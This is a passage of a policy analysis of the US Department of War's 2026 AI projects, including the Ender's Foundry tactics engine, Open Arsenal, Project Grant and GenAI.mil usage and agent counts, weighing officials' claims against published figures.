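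Using live data also gives the enemy a way to mislead the engine. DARPA says that adversaries should be unable to "poison" the commander's judgement, but an enemy who knows that the engine learns from sensors can stage activity for them to detect. He could send cheap drones from the north every day for a week, wait for the engine to move the defences, and then attack from the south. A staff officer can be fooled this way too, but may find seven identical attacks suspicious.

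The timetable is slow for a pace-setting project. Companies had until 9 July to submit proposals, the same day the first demonstrations by users were due, so DISCORD cannot have supplied the demonstration for Ender's Foundry. CDAO may have met its deadline with an existing simulator, but it has not said so. DARPA plans to pick several teams for two one-year phases of work. Even if they had started the day after proposals were due, they would not finish until July 2028. DARPA does not seem to have announced any winners by early December.

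Two years is quick for research this difficult, but it means that, on the public evidence, Ender's Foundry was a research programme that had barely begun in 2026.

### Why winning tactics can fail outside the simulator

The batteries at the depot are an example of a simple error, a wrong number that one exercise can correct. The search for good tactics itself creates an error that is harder to correct. Suppose the software tries 10,000 tactics that would each win half the time in the field, and the simulator's estimate for each is randomly off by about five percentage points (one standard deviation). The best-looking tactic will typically appear to win about 69 per cent of the time, so the software will recommend it even though it will win only half the time in the field.

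The more tactics the software tries, the more likely it is to find one that works better in the simulator than it would in reality. Engineers can reduce this problem by testing the best few tactics in a second simulator with different weaknesses, and then in a live trial. This is a strong argument for the sim-ops loop, and for paying for more exercises as well as more computers.

An enemy's decisions are harder to simulate than his drones because an opponent who keeps losing will try something else, while the laws of physics stay the same. Much of the recent evidence comes from wargames in which language models play governments and commanders. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute, and concludes that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. *War Games and the Limits of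 AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026), co-written by Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who runs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, also discusses the models' tendency to escalate once the stakes become open-ended.

Officers cannot correct for a simulated commander's behavior unless they know its cause. A simulated Chinese commander might fire missiles on the third day of a blockade because the scenario really is dangerous, because the model learned from thousands of thrillers in which someone always attacks, or because the game's rules reward action. The Pentagon should change its plan in the first case and the simulator in the other two.

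Cohen (2026) is more pessimistic in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, arguing that even a language model that could mirror human decisions would not capture "how weird people are". Her point is strongest for a crisis that depends on two or three leaders, and weaker for the depot, where the attackers' odd habits will partly cancel out over a hundred attacks.

Matlin (2026) makes the most demanding proposal, arguing in *Position* that no wargame using language models should inform plans, doctrine or crisis decisions without a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe for that use. One reason is that the same kind of model may both play a country and referee the game. Its output then determines what the country attempts and whether the attempt succeeds, so an error about, say, how easily a fleet can break a blockade goes uncorrected. Matlin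 would use today's open-ended wargames only to look for faults in AI agents that influence decisions.

These objections may apply to only part of Ender's Foundry. DARPA's public call lists simplified physics models, game theory and methods for controlling machines, but does not mention language models. It would still be reasonable to ask for a safety case, because a tactics engine that reads live sensors is designed to influence decisions.

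The Marine Corps has begun an experiment that should provide better evidence about human opponents. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, troops, civilian staff and contractors will play against an AI in online wargames involving drone swarms and carrier groups. The Marine Corps says the AI, developed by the company Strategy Robot, does not follow a script and adapts as its opponent changes plans. Months of games should show whether determined people can find a trick that beats it every time. The tournament cannot show whether the AI's tactics would work at sea, because both sides play inside the same software. The Marines have not linked the tournament to Ender's Foundry.

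In *All Players*, a call for bids that closed on 8 June, the Defense Innovation Unit says that the department cannot rehearse its war plans "at the scale and speed required for modern warfare". The unit wants more than 100 people to train together in one simulated battle. Today's aircraft simulators each copy one model of plane and take up too much space and power, so it wants compact cockpits that software can switch from one fighter to another. One likely site is an Air Force training centre at Elmendorf in Alaska.

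The same call describes a problem that Ender's Foundry will also face. Players in one battle may have different security clearances, and the department's existing simulation network cannot yet handle a mix of messages at different classification levels. If a stealth fighter in the game uses a secret sensor to detect a ship, an allied player may need to know where the ship is without learning how the fighter found it. The unit does not name Ender's Foundry, but the two would fit together well, since a hundred pilots could test a tactic from DARPA's engine by trying to make it fail.

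### Open Arsenal: from a captured drone to a response

Technical intelligence, or TechINT, is knowledge of foreign weapons and equipment gained by observing, capturing or analysing them. The Department of War memo says Open Arsenal will speed up the development of new military capabilities from this knowledge, "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". Whether hours are realistic depends on the capability being developed.

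The table follows an invented case, and its times are rough estimates. American jammers block the two radio frequencies that an enemy's drones normally use, but a new drone avoids the jamming by switching to a third. Troops recover one that has crashed.

| Step | What happens | Could it take hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Troops make sure the drone will not explode and send it to specialists | Only if the specialists are nearby |
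| Analysis | Specialists copy its memory, measure its signals and find the third frequency | Yes, for a familiar design, and AI can help to read the code |
| Choice of response | Engineers decide whether to jam the drone, shoot it down or hide from it | Yes |
| Software change | Programmers add the third frequency to the jammer | Yes |
| Hardware change | A factory makes a new antenna or a new interceptor | No, weeks at best and often years |
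| Testing | Engineers check that the jammer stops the drone and does not block friendly radios | Yes for a simple bench test, but much longer for anything that flies or explodes |
| Delivery | Units receive the update | Yes over a network, but not if somebody has to carry it to each jammer |

The promise of a response within hours is therefore believable for a software change to equipment that troops already have, provided the hardware can support it. If the jammer's antenna cannot transmit on the third frequency, no software change will help, and the response has to wait for a factory to build new hardware.

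AI also saves very different amounts of time in the two cases. If a software update takes ten days and analysis accounts for nine of them, cutting the analysis to an hour gets the update to troops in about a day. If a new interceptor takes three years, including one month of analysis, the same improvement saves less than 3 per cent. Factories still have to order parts and train workers, and safety engineers have to drop, heat and shake the warhead to make sure it explodes only when it should.

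When the memo came out, Breaking Defense similarly suggested that Open Arsenal might mean quickly updating weapons' software and "mission data files" to counter newly discovered enemy technology. A mission data file lists the radar signals an aircraft may encounter and the source of each, so that its computer can identify them. If an enemy introduces a new radar, specialists can add its signal to the file without modifying the aircraft, which could save a pilot's life. "Weapons in hours" would then mean updating existing weapons within hours, a more modest goal than the memo's wording suggests.

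Rushing this work can cause false alarms. If analysts describe the new radar too loosely, the aircraft may mistake a civilian ship's radar for it and warn the pilot of a missile battery. Testing the file against a large library of ordinary signals would catch many such errors. Computers can also run that test in hours, so Open Arsenal can deliver software quickly without skipping the checks, though this may not hold for hardware.

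Officials have said little more about Open Arsenal. Mapes told Federal News Network only that the project would turn intelligence into operational capabilities faster. Stanley came closer to explaining the idea in a part of his testimony that does not mention Open Arsenal. He praised Ukraine's cheap drones, but said the ability to identify battlefield problems and deploy solutions "at the speed of warfare" mattered more than their cost. Ukraine has an advantage that is hard to copy in peacetime, because it gets newly downed enemy equipment every day.

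### The divide between Title 10 and Title 50

Stanley told the subcommittee that Open Arsenal and Project Grant work by "breaking down barriers between Title 10 and Title 50 data". In the US Code, the collection of federal laws, Title 10 governs the armed forces and Title 50 covers national security more broadly, including most intelligence law. Officials use the numbers as shorthand for military and intelligence data, which have different approval procedures and congressional oversight committees, and are often kept on different computer networks.

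A brigade's recording of a drone in flight would count as military data, while an intercepted call from the factory that built the drone would count as intelligence. An engineer who works on jammers may have the recording but no access to the call, in which a manager mentions the drone's third frequency. The engineer would then spend weeks finding a frequency that the government already has on record.

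In his January speech, Hegseth complained that too much data was "locked behind Title 10 or Title 50 stovepipes". He ordered Brad Hansell, the under secretary for intelligence and security, to make appropriate intelligence data available for developing weapons, which is essentially Open Arsenal's purpose. He also warned that officials who persistently block access could lose their posts, and their organisations could lose funding, within the limits of the law.

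Some barriers deserve this treatment, such as two databases that cannot exchange files because nobody paid to connect them, but others protect people. If the information about the frequency came from an engineer in the factory, and American jammers start blocking it two days after he passed it on, the enemy will look for a traitor among the few who knew. Removing his name from the report does not help, because the jamming itself gives him away. An intelligence officer might reasonably ask the Army to wait until troops have captured a drone, so that the enemy has another explanation for the jamming. Other rules limit what the government may do with information about Americans, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive those that Congress wrote into law.

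Training AI models on classified data makes access harder to control. Stanley described plans for large computing centres to train models on "national scale classified datasets". A model trained on a classified file may reveal its contents to users without the right clearance, whereas a database can block them from opening it. The department would therefore need separate models for different clearances, or would have to keep the most sensitive files out of training and let the model retrieve them only for users with permission.

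Officials have not said which intelligence databases they have opened since January, to whom, or whether any weapon has changed as a result. One declassified example, such as a jammer update with the dates of capture and delivery, would be more informative about Open Arsenal than everything published so far.

### A hackathon, and a contest with the same name

Officials have linked only one public event to Open Arsenal, a Navy AI hackathon held in San Diego from 16 to 19 June 2026. CDAO said beforehand that troops and technology companies would build "working software for mission-critical challenges" and directly support pace-setting projects like Open Arsenal and Enterprise Agents. The event used the Navy chief technology officer's Structured Challenges framework, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Seeks Participants for Software Hackathon*.

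CDAO did not say which challenges belonged to which project. Beast Code (2026), a software company, describes competing that month in Warhacker, a hackathon in San Diego organised by the company Defense Unicorns. This was probably the same event. Beast Code's team worked on an inefficient shipyard process, which has no obvious connection to foreign weapons and would fit Enterprise Agents better. Other teams may have worked on technical intelligence, though secret data about foreign weapons would be difficult to use at an event full of commercial companies.

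Four days are enough to write a program that sorts photographs of captured equipment, but connecting it to a classified network would still require the security approvals that slow down every other project.

A government software contest called Prometheus Flame also uses the name Open Arsenal, but it may be unrelated to the Pentagon project. Open Arsenal's *Prometheus Flame* describes a competition for software that runs autonomous vehicles and their equipment, with more than $10 million in funding and trials planned every three months from September 2026. "Open" here seems to refer to open-source code and shared technical standards. The site does not mention CDAO, technical intelligence, or the pace-setting projects. Until an official connects the two, the contest's trials are not evidence of progress by Hegseth's project.

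### Project Grant and the problem of measuring deterrence

In January, Breaking Defense called Project Grant the "most mysteriously described" of the new projects, and officials have done little to clarify it since. Mapes briefly explained most of the other projects to Federal News Network but repeated the memo's sentence for this one. Stanley told Congress that the project would use the newly combined data to shift deterrence towards "dynamic pressure", and that Indo-Pacific Command was co-leading it.

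The name Project Grant is unexplained. It may honour Ulysses S. Grant, the Union general who in 1864 ordered several armies to attack at once so that the Confederates could not move troops between fronts. That would suit a project about pressure. However, Stanley writes GRANT in capitals, so it may be an acronym.

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by convincing them that they would fail or lose too much. Suppose a government values an island at 100, thinks an invasion has a 60 per cent chance of success and expects losses worth 50 from invading. Its expected net gain is 60 minus 50, or 10, so it invades. A rival can deter it by denial, for instance by placing enough missiles on the island to cut the chance of success to 40 per cent, which lowers the expected net gain to minus 10. The rival can also deter it by punishment, such as threatening sanctions that would raise its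 losses to 70, which also lowers the expected net gain to minus 10. Both methods depend on what the invader believes, so it must know about the missiles or think the threat of sanctions is real.

The memo proposes replacing "static postures and speculation" with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". A static posture is presumably a force that stays much the same from month to month, such as a fixed number of aircraft at a base in Japan. "Speculation" fairly describes much of what governments say about the effect of such a force, because an opponent who has been deterred looks the same as one who never meant to attack.

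Waiting for evidence does not help much. If a policy cuts the risk of an invasion from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent, it is a major success. Yet the chance of ten peaceful years is about 82 per cent without the policy and 90 per cent with it. An analyst who sees ten peaceful years therefore learns almost nothing about whether the policy worked, and cannot rerun the decade without it to compare.

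Project Grant would have to measure something that happens more often than war. The memo's term "interpretable" could mean that analysts can tell what an opponent's reaction signifies, or it could have its usual meaning in AI research, that people can understand why a model gave a particular answer. A useful tool would need to be interpretable in both senses.

### What "dynamic pressure" might mean

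Officials have not said what Project Grant does, so the three possibilities here are interpretations.

Project Grant might be a tool for measuring how Chinese forces react to American military moves. Indo-Pacific Command already moves ships and bombers around the Pacific and holds exercises there. Software could compare each move with what Chinese forces did next, using satellite images, ship positions and intercepted signals. This reading best explains why Stanley connects the project with intelligence data, which can capture private reactions that reveal more than public ones. It would also be the least risky version, because the command would only be studying things it already does.

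The command could even borrow a method from medicine and pick some bomber patrol dates at random from a list of acceptable ones, then compare weeks with and without a patrol. If it sends bombers only when tension is high, it cannot separate the effect of the patrol from the effect of the tension. Even with random dates, the result could be hard to interpret. If Chinese flights near Taiwan fall from 20 a day to 12 after the patrols, China may have backed down, or it may be resting its crews and repairing aircraft before a larger operation. China could also fly less on purpose if it learned that the Americans were counting.

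Project Grant might instead be a simulated opponent that forecasts how Chinese leaders would react to each option. Indo-Pacific Command has relevant experience. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reports that the command was preparing to use AI decision aids from a project called Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an exercise in which its staff face a simulated enemy. A forecast could warn a commander that a move meant as a signal would look like preparation for an attack. But it would have the problem that League and Dawson describe. A simulated opponent that escalates for unknown reasons could make the command too timid to send a useful signal, or persuade it that war is coming and that it should strike first.

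The most ambitious possibility is a continuous campaign in which software helps choose a new move every few days, tracks the reaction and adjusts. A carrier might turn north on Monday, and a missile unit might appear on a different island on Thursday. This is the most literal reading of "dynamic pressure", and there is a serious argument for it. An opponent can spend years planning around a fixed force, but would have to keep revising a plan against forces that keep moving, and each resulting delay would contribute a little to deterrence by denial.

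The command's public statements also fit denial. A month before the memo, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who led Indo-Pacific Command, joined Michael for the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design*, a panel on using AI to gain an advantage over China. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Paparo said he was confident of prevailing in a conflict but "concerned about the bill that we could potentially pay". He wanted to reduce that bill. An opponent who expects to lose quickly has less reason to start a conflict, but Paparo was speaking about AI in general, before anyone had publicly named Project Grant.

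Escalation is the main worry about a campaign of this kind. If each side answers the other's last move with one 10 per cent stronger, the pressure is about 2.6 times as high after ten moves, but if each answer is 10 per cent weaker, it falls to about a third. Small differences in how strongly each side reacts therefore determine whether a confrontation fades or grows, and neither side can see the rule the other uses to choose its response. AI would also shorten the time between moves, so ten moves that once took a year, with ambassadors talking in between, might take a month.

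Researchers see this pressure for speed on both sides. Watson (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that AI shifts military advantage from explosive power to the speed of decisions, which greatly affects the credibility of deterrence and crisis stability in the Indo-Pacific. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, rivals' plans for "intelligentized warfare" push American forces to adopt AI faster to preserve deterrence. Project Grant is meant to prevent war, but if China reasons the same way about it, both countries could have less time to stop one.

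A commander could limit the danger with fairly simple rules. The software could propose moves but never order them, the command could wait a fixed number of days between moves, and some moves, such as anything near nuclear forces, could be excluded. The commander could also use the measuring tool to look for signs that pressure is making things worse, because a system that counts only Chinese retreats as results will tend to recommend more pressure whether or not China retreats.

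## GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents: evidence from usage figures

About 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). It is the only one of the seven projects that large numbers of ordinary staff have tried, and officials have given new usage figures for it nearly every month. Some of these figures contradict each other, and usage figures alone do not show whether the work was useful. Enterprise Agents is harder to follow because staff build their office agents on GenAI.mil, and officials rarely give separate figures for the two projects.

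### What a user gets

When GenAI.mil launched on 9 December 2025, a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link appeared on users' screens. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that at least one senior Army official and the people in that office wondered whether hackers had sent it. According to Joint Base San Antonio, an email from Hegseth and posters around the Pentagon reassured them.

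Staff with a government identity card and a computer on the department's unclassified network can log in to question a chatbot, upload files, search the web, request longer research reports and return to old conversations. The most useful of these features for office work is file upload. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a guide for technical staff, explains that the software finds the relevant passages in an uploaded document and has the model answer from them. An engineer could upload a long military standard and ask which tests a supplier must run on a microchip. Answering from the document makes invented answers less likely, but the model cannot detect whether the engineer has uploaded an outdated version.

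Olness also describes a link to the War Data Platform, through which the engineer could ask which chips had failed those tests and who made them. The AI has the same permissions as the user, so it cannot read financial records that the user may not open. He writes that this is "happening now", though he labels his most ambitious examples "visionary". His backup slides include the AI prompt he used to start the presentation. The presentation is therefore an example of office work done with AI, which is also a reason to check its technical claims.

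Staff may not enter classified information, personal data or health records, which seriously limits some of the intended users. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that much of the suitable work is in human resources, logistics and contracting. A personnel clerk, for example, can ask for a draft job description but cannot paste in the jobholder's file.

Pentagon and OpenAI officials said on background that they do not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

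### Which models arrived, and when

Every model on the site is approved for impact level 5 (IL5). The department's impact levels set how sensitive the data on a cloud system may be, and IL5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

| Date | What staff could use from then on |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | Google's Gemini for Government |
| 10 March 2026 | Agent Designer, a Gemini tool for building AI agents |
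| 27 April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash |
| 31 August 2026 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government |

*The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (CDAO, 2025) described Gemini as "the first of several" models, but it was the only one for almost nine months. The department signed an agreement for Grok in December and announced it in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. Hegseth said in his January speech that Grok would go live "later this month" (Lopez), but it arrived seven months late, after Musk had merged xAI with SpaceX.

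ChatGPT took almost as long. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced it on 9 February, and an OpenAI official said in June that it would probably be ready in early July. Staff got it on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. A former defence official told Nextgov that preparing a model for the site is "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for it, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. These checks help protect the sensitive documents that the site holds from across the military. Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but it is absent because of the company's dispute with the department over how the military may use it.

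### The 30-day rule

Three models allow a rough test of Hegseth's order to have new models in use within 30 days of public release.

| Model | Public release | On GenAI.mil | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | December 2025 | 27 April 2026 | About four months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Late April 2026 | About eight weeks, after a preview |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Before the end of August 2026 | Promised "soon" on 31 August | Not known |

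Google released 3.0 Flash before Hegseth signed the memo, so the rule did not strictly cover it, although more than three months of the delay came after he signed it. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) gives the date the department announced both Gemini models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the fairest test of the memo's 30-day limit because Google released it after the memo and already had a working product on GenAI.mil. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, was pleased that staff had the model "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers. That delay is nearly twice the limit, but staff had already used the model in preview for several weeks. If the preview began at least 26 days before the full launch, Google met the deadline on a generous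 reading of "deployed".

DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reports that ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.4 Terra, although GPT-5.6 Terra was already OpenAI's latest model. Whether this missed the strategy's deadline for deploying new models depends on how long GPT-5.6 Terra had been on sale. Now that OpenAI's environment has passed the security checks, the time it takes to replace one version with the next will be more informative than the version it launched with.

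The rule also conflicts with a concern Stanley raised in September, when he said the spread of AI into every product "scares me", mainly because the department and industry lack the computing power to run it all. He wants to match the size of each model to its task. For a clerk who wants an email shortened, a smaller model would do the job at a fraction of the cost of the newest and largest one. Hegseth's rule makes sense for code and difficult analysis, but applying it to every request would use up computing power that Stanley says is scarce.

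### "At all classification levels"

The memo promises models to three million people "at all classification levels". Most of those people have no top-secret clearance, so this must mean that each person will get AI on the networks they are already allowed to use. By late September 2026, the department had delivered the unclassified part of that promise.

Officials kept describing access at higher classification levels as a plan. In the spring Mapes told Federal News Network that further models would be available at all levels, with more coming online in the next few months. Around 30 June Stanley said that "we're looking at" higher levels, according to Smith. On 22 September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, told a conference that the department was still "going to" put leading models on SIPR, its secret network, on JWICS, its top-secret network, and into special access programmes, which have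 even tighter controls. CDAO's website describes the project as offering models at "IL-5 and above", which visitors could easily take to mean that the higher levels are already available.

Secret and top-secret work is harder to support because it needs its own cloud, physically cut off from other systems, as Michael explained in June, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The department has to own or reserve the computers for that cloud, and someone has to transfer each new model onto them. The memo sets no deadline for this work, so the department is not late.

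An intelligence analyst who works all day with secret reports gets much less from GenAI.mil than a contracting officer does. Staff on classified networks have other AI tools, such as Maven, and Olness mentions Ask Sage as a possible tool for standards work on the secret network.

### Counting the users

Some usage counts come from the department's own announcements, such as CDAO (2026), and others from remarks at conferences. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives the largest count.

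| Date (2026) | Count | Named in |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1 million within a month of launch | Nextgov |
| 2 February | 1.1 million "unique users" | DefenseScoop |
| 14 May | More than 1.2 million users | Stanley |
| 12 June | 1.5 million people "every day" | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | More than 1.6 million have used it | CDAO |
| About 30 June | 1.7 million users | Smith |
| 22 September | 1.7 million have used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day | Harper |
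| 24 September | More than 2 million users in one week | Graham |

The last two rows cannot both be right if they count the same thing, because a site cannot have more users in one week than it has ever had in total. The 1.7 million figure may have been out of date, since officials had been repeating it since June. Or the 2 million may include visits, or people using other AI tools.

Michael was almost certainly wrong to say that 1.5 million people use the site "every day." In May his office reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts (questions or instructions typed to a model), according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The site had been open for about 115 working days, so staff had typed an average of roughly 500,000 prompts per working day. For 1.5 million people to use it daily in June, even at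 one prompt each, activity would have had to triple within weeks. He probably meant that 1.5 million people had used it at some point. Mazol's figure of half a million regular users is more believable and much more useful.

The same totals work out to about 44 prompts per user over 23 weeks, or roughly two a week. On its website, CDAO reports 1 million users and nearly 40 million prompts, a similar ratio of about 40 each. Two prompts a week is very light use, equivalent to asking for one summary and then a shorter version.

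These averages can hide very uneven use. If a tenth of the 1.3 million users typed four-fifths of the prompts, those 130,000 people would have typed about 350 each, enough for a habit, while everyone else would have typed about ten and rarely used the site. That would still be worthwhile, since according to Michael only 80,000 people in the department used any generative AI before the launch. If CDAO published how many people used the site in at least three of the past four weeks, that figure would be enough to distinguish this pattern from occasional use by everyone.

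Stanley's figure of 1.2 million users in May is 40 per cent of a workforce of three million. The September figure of 1.7 million is 57 per cent of that workforce, or 49 per cent of Michael's total of 3.5 million people. It would make little sense to aim for 100 per cent. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in Michael's office, pointed out that the department employs many mechanics, who spend their days "turning wrenches". He told DefenseScoop that he was less interested in the number of users than in the savings (*Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026).

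Officials also disagree about why people log in. On 23 April the department's chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, told Nextgov that the growth was "organic" because the department does not dictate how staff use AI. The same day, Glassman said that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil and that staff were "pressurized to use it". Glassman's account fits Hegseth's launch email, which told every member of the department to log in "immediately". Continued use months later is therefore better evidence that the site is useful than a first login.

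Administrative changes can also raise the number of users. By February, five of the six military services had adopted GenAI.mil over older systems. In June, CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, its search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto the site. A lawyer who had searched those documents for years would now count as a GenAI.mil user without working any differently.

### Who has had training

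By May CDAO had trained more than 30,000 people, or one for every 40 users. A month later Michael said that 50,000 had signed up and that there was a waiting list.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Olness's guide, which says all users must complete training on the rules, data security and how to recognise invented answers. The most likely explanation is that CDAO counts only longer courses, while a short online module satisfies the requirement. If the 30,000 includes everyone who has had any training, about 39 in 40 users started without training.

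Many people can write a useful prompt without a course because they use chatbots at home. Training matters more for judging the answers and building agents. *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*, an article from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, reports that agents drew the sharpest questions at a workshop at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, and notes that access "is not the same as fluency". The overfull room suggests that people want more teaching than the department has been able to supply.

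### Enterprise Agents and its playbook

Hegseth asked Enterprise Agents to build "the playbook for rapid and secure AI agent development and deployment". He did not define "playbook", but it presumably means a standard method that any office can follow to build an agent and get it approved, so that a finance team in Ohio, for example, does not have to start from scratch.

If the team wants an agent that checks travel claims, someone must decide which records it may read and whether it can reject a claim or only flag it for a person, and must test it on old claims with known mistakes. The method also has to cover maintenance, because military staff change jobs every few years. If the captain who built the agent leaves and the travel rules change the next month, the agent will keep applying the old rules until somebody notices.

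CDAO's website repeats the memo's sentence about the project and gives no date for the playbook. Mapes added only that the project would focus on agents for "enterprise workflows". The reusable "playbooks" that the Department of War advertised in its August announcement of Grok are a product feature that lets users save their own procedures, not the project's playbook.

The most promising related work is CDAO's GenAI.mil Task Force. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that the task force has been streamlining work at the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. This resembles how Project Maven's engineers worked with analysts. A written record of which changes helped those two units and which failed would be a good first chapter of a playbook.

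### How staff build an agent

Staff have been building agents without waiting for a standard method. Google announced Agent Designer on 10 March (Kelly, 2026, *Gemini for Government*), and within weeks it was the main way to build an agent on GenAI.mil.

Agent Designer requires no programming. Users describe a job in ordinary English, by answering the tool's questions or writing the instructions themselves. They can attach documents for the agent to use, test it and share it with colleagues. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggests agents that write after-action reports (a unit's account of what went well and badly in an exercise), turn images into memos or analyse financial data. In July, an Air Force captain from CDAO taught Pacific Fleet sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

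Many agents do simple jobs. At Tinker, instructors showed how to build one that answers questions from a single official document, such as the Air Force's rules on dress and appearance. An airman can ask whether a particular pair of boots is allowed and get an answer in seconds. This saves searching a long PDF, and a mistake does little harm.

Stanley gave Congress two examples with higher stakes. One agent searches the US Code to help staff meet legal requirements. The other offers "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict", the rules on whom and what soldiers may attack. Such guidance is useful to a student preparing for an exam, but it would be a bad way for an officer to decide whether to fire on a building, and that use would contradict what officials say about keeping the site's models out of combat. Stanley does not say whether he meant study or combat. A playbook could make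 this clear by marking some agents as suitable for study only.

### Counting the agents

Published counts of agents differ even more than counts of users. By mid-April, staff had built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks and run them 1.1 million times, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). A month later, Stanley told Congress that the platform had "deployed" more than 60,000 through what he called its Agent Factory. In late June, CDAO said that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands", and about a week later Stanley gave a figure of more than 100,000.

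Stanley's figure of 60,000 makes sense if it counts agents deployed rather than agents built. A user might make three drafts of an agent that handles travel and share only the last, which would count as three built and one deployed. On that reading, about 58 per cent of the April total would have been deployed, a fairly high share for a new tool. He may instead have been using an old figure or counting a different set of agents.

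CDAO's "hundreds of thousands" makes sense only if it meant agents built. Digital Today reported that staff were adding more than 20,000 agents a week in early May. At that rate, the total would have reached about 300,000 by late June. Stanley's later "more than 100,000" is technically true of 300,000 but an odd way to describe it, so he was probably repeating April's number.

In the April figures, agents averaged fewer than 11 runs each, including their builders' test runs. Digital Today reports about 180,000 runs a week, or fewer than two for each of April's agents. Popular agents must account for many of those. If the top 1,000 each ran 100 times a week, the other 102,000 would have 80,000 runs between them, and at least 22,000 would not run at all that week.

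Unused agents are to be expected and do little harm. Agents that people keep using after maintenance stops are a bigger problem. The Tinker workshop suggested the Air Force's recently updated fitness rules as another good subject for an agent. An agent built on the previous version would still present the old rules as current, and an airman could train for the wrong test. If a hundred bases have each built their own fitness agent, someone at each base has to remember to replace the document.

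One official agent for each regulation, owned by the office that writes the regulation, would avoid this. GAMECHANGER already has the documents in one place. CDAO could also delete any agent that nobody has run for 90 days, after warning its owner. Both rules would be easy to put in a playbook and would make the agent count smaller but more meaningful.

### Mistakes and sensitive data

Michael said there was "risk in everything" when asked in June about "hallucinations", the false statements that language models sometimes produce. He pointed to the site's guardrails, its written policies and the training. He also compared AI to a web browser, which staff could use to look up things the department forbids.

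The comparison works for deliberate misuse, but it is a poor answer to the question. A browser shows pages that people wrote, whereas a language model writes new text that may contain errors found nowhere else, and a policy against misuse does not protect an honest employee who believes them. The IL5 approval does not help either. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* notes that the approval covers the environment and the information a tool may handle, but does not establish which model is more accurate.

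Olness treats the problem more seriously, warning that false connections are more dangerous than invented text. An AI could get every number right and still attribute a part's frequent failures to the standard it was built to, when the real cause was a problem in the supply chain. The department might then rewrite a good standard and keep buying from the bad supplier. He tells staff to check the cited passage in the original document, look at the underlying data and ask a colleague to review the analysis before anyone acts on it.

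The addition of ChatGPT and Grok gives staff another way to check answers. Lopez suggests in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that they can now get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing answers will catch some mistakes that only one model makes, but not a mistake in the uploaded document, because all three models will repeat it.

The department keeps the site's models separate from the commercial versions, and the companies may not train their public models on what staff type. This is safer than an employee pasting a draft contract into a chatbot at home. A less obvious risk comes from combining harmless facts. One unclassified record might show that a base ordered a pump, another that the pump belongs to a certain class of submarine, and a third that the supplier needs four months to deliver it. Together they show that a submarine may be unable to sail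 until spring, which could be secret. An analyst might need a week to combine these records by hand, and would have time to realise what she was doing. An AI connected to the War Data Platform could combine them in one answer, so Olness asks users to take "extreme caution" when mixing datasets.

### Time saved

Kliger's team gave Nextgov two of the most specific examples. A user at Navy Recruiting Command built an automated database for managing personnel and accounts in three months instead of several years, and expects it to save about ten weeks of work a year. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the time needed to draft statements of work, which tell a contractor what to deliver, "from weeks to hours". This helped the laboratory secure $1 million in last-minute funding.

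Both examples are believable, since language models are especially good at writing code and drafting routine documents. But officials picked them from more than a million users, and neither the Navy user nor the director is named. "Several years" is also an estimate, since nobody did the project the slow way.

The favourite example is drafting reports to Congress. Michael says AI can draft a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. After a team lost staff, Glassman told it to use GenAI.mil for a report, and a week later the team told him the report was its best in five years. He did not say which report it was, and the team was judging its own work.

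Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, according to Fortune (2026), which cites GAO data. If each took 200 hours and AI cut that to five hours, the department would save 273,000 hours, or the work of about 130 people for a year.

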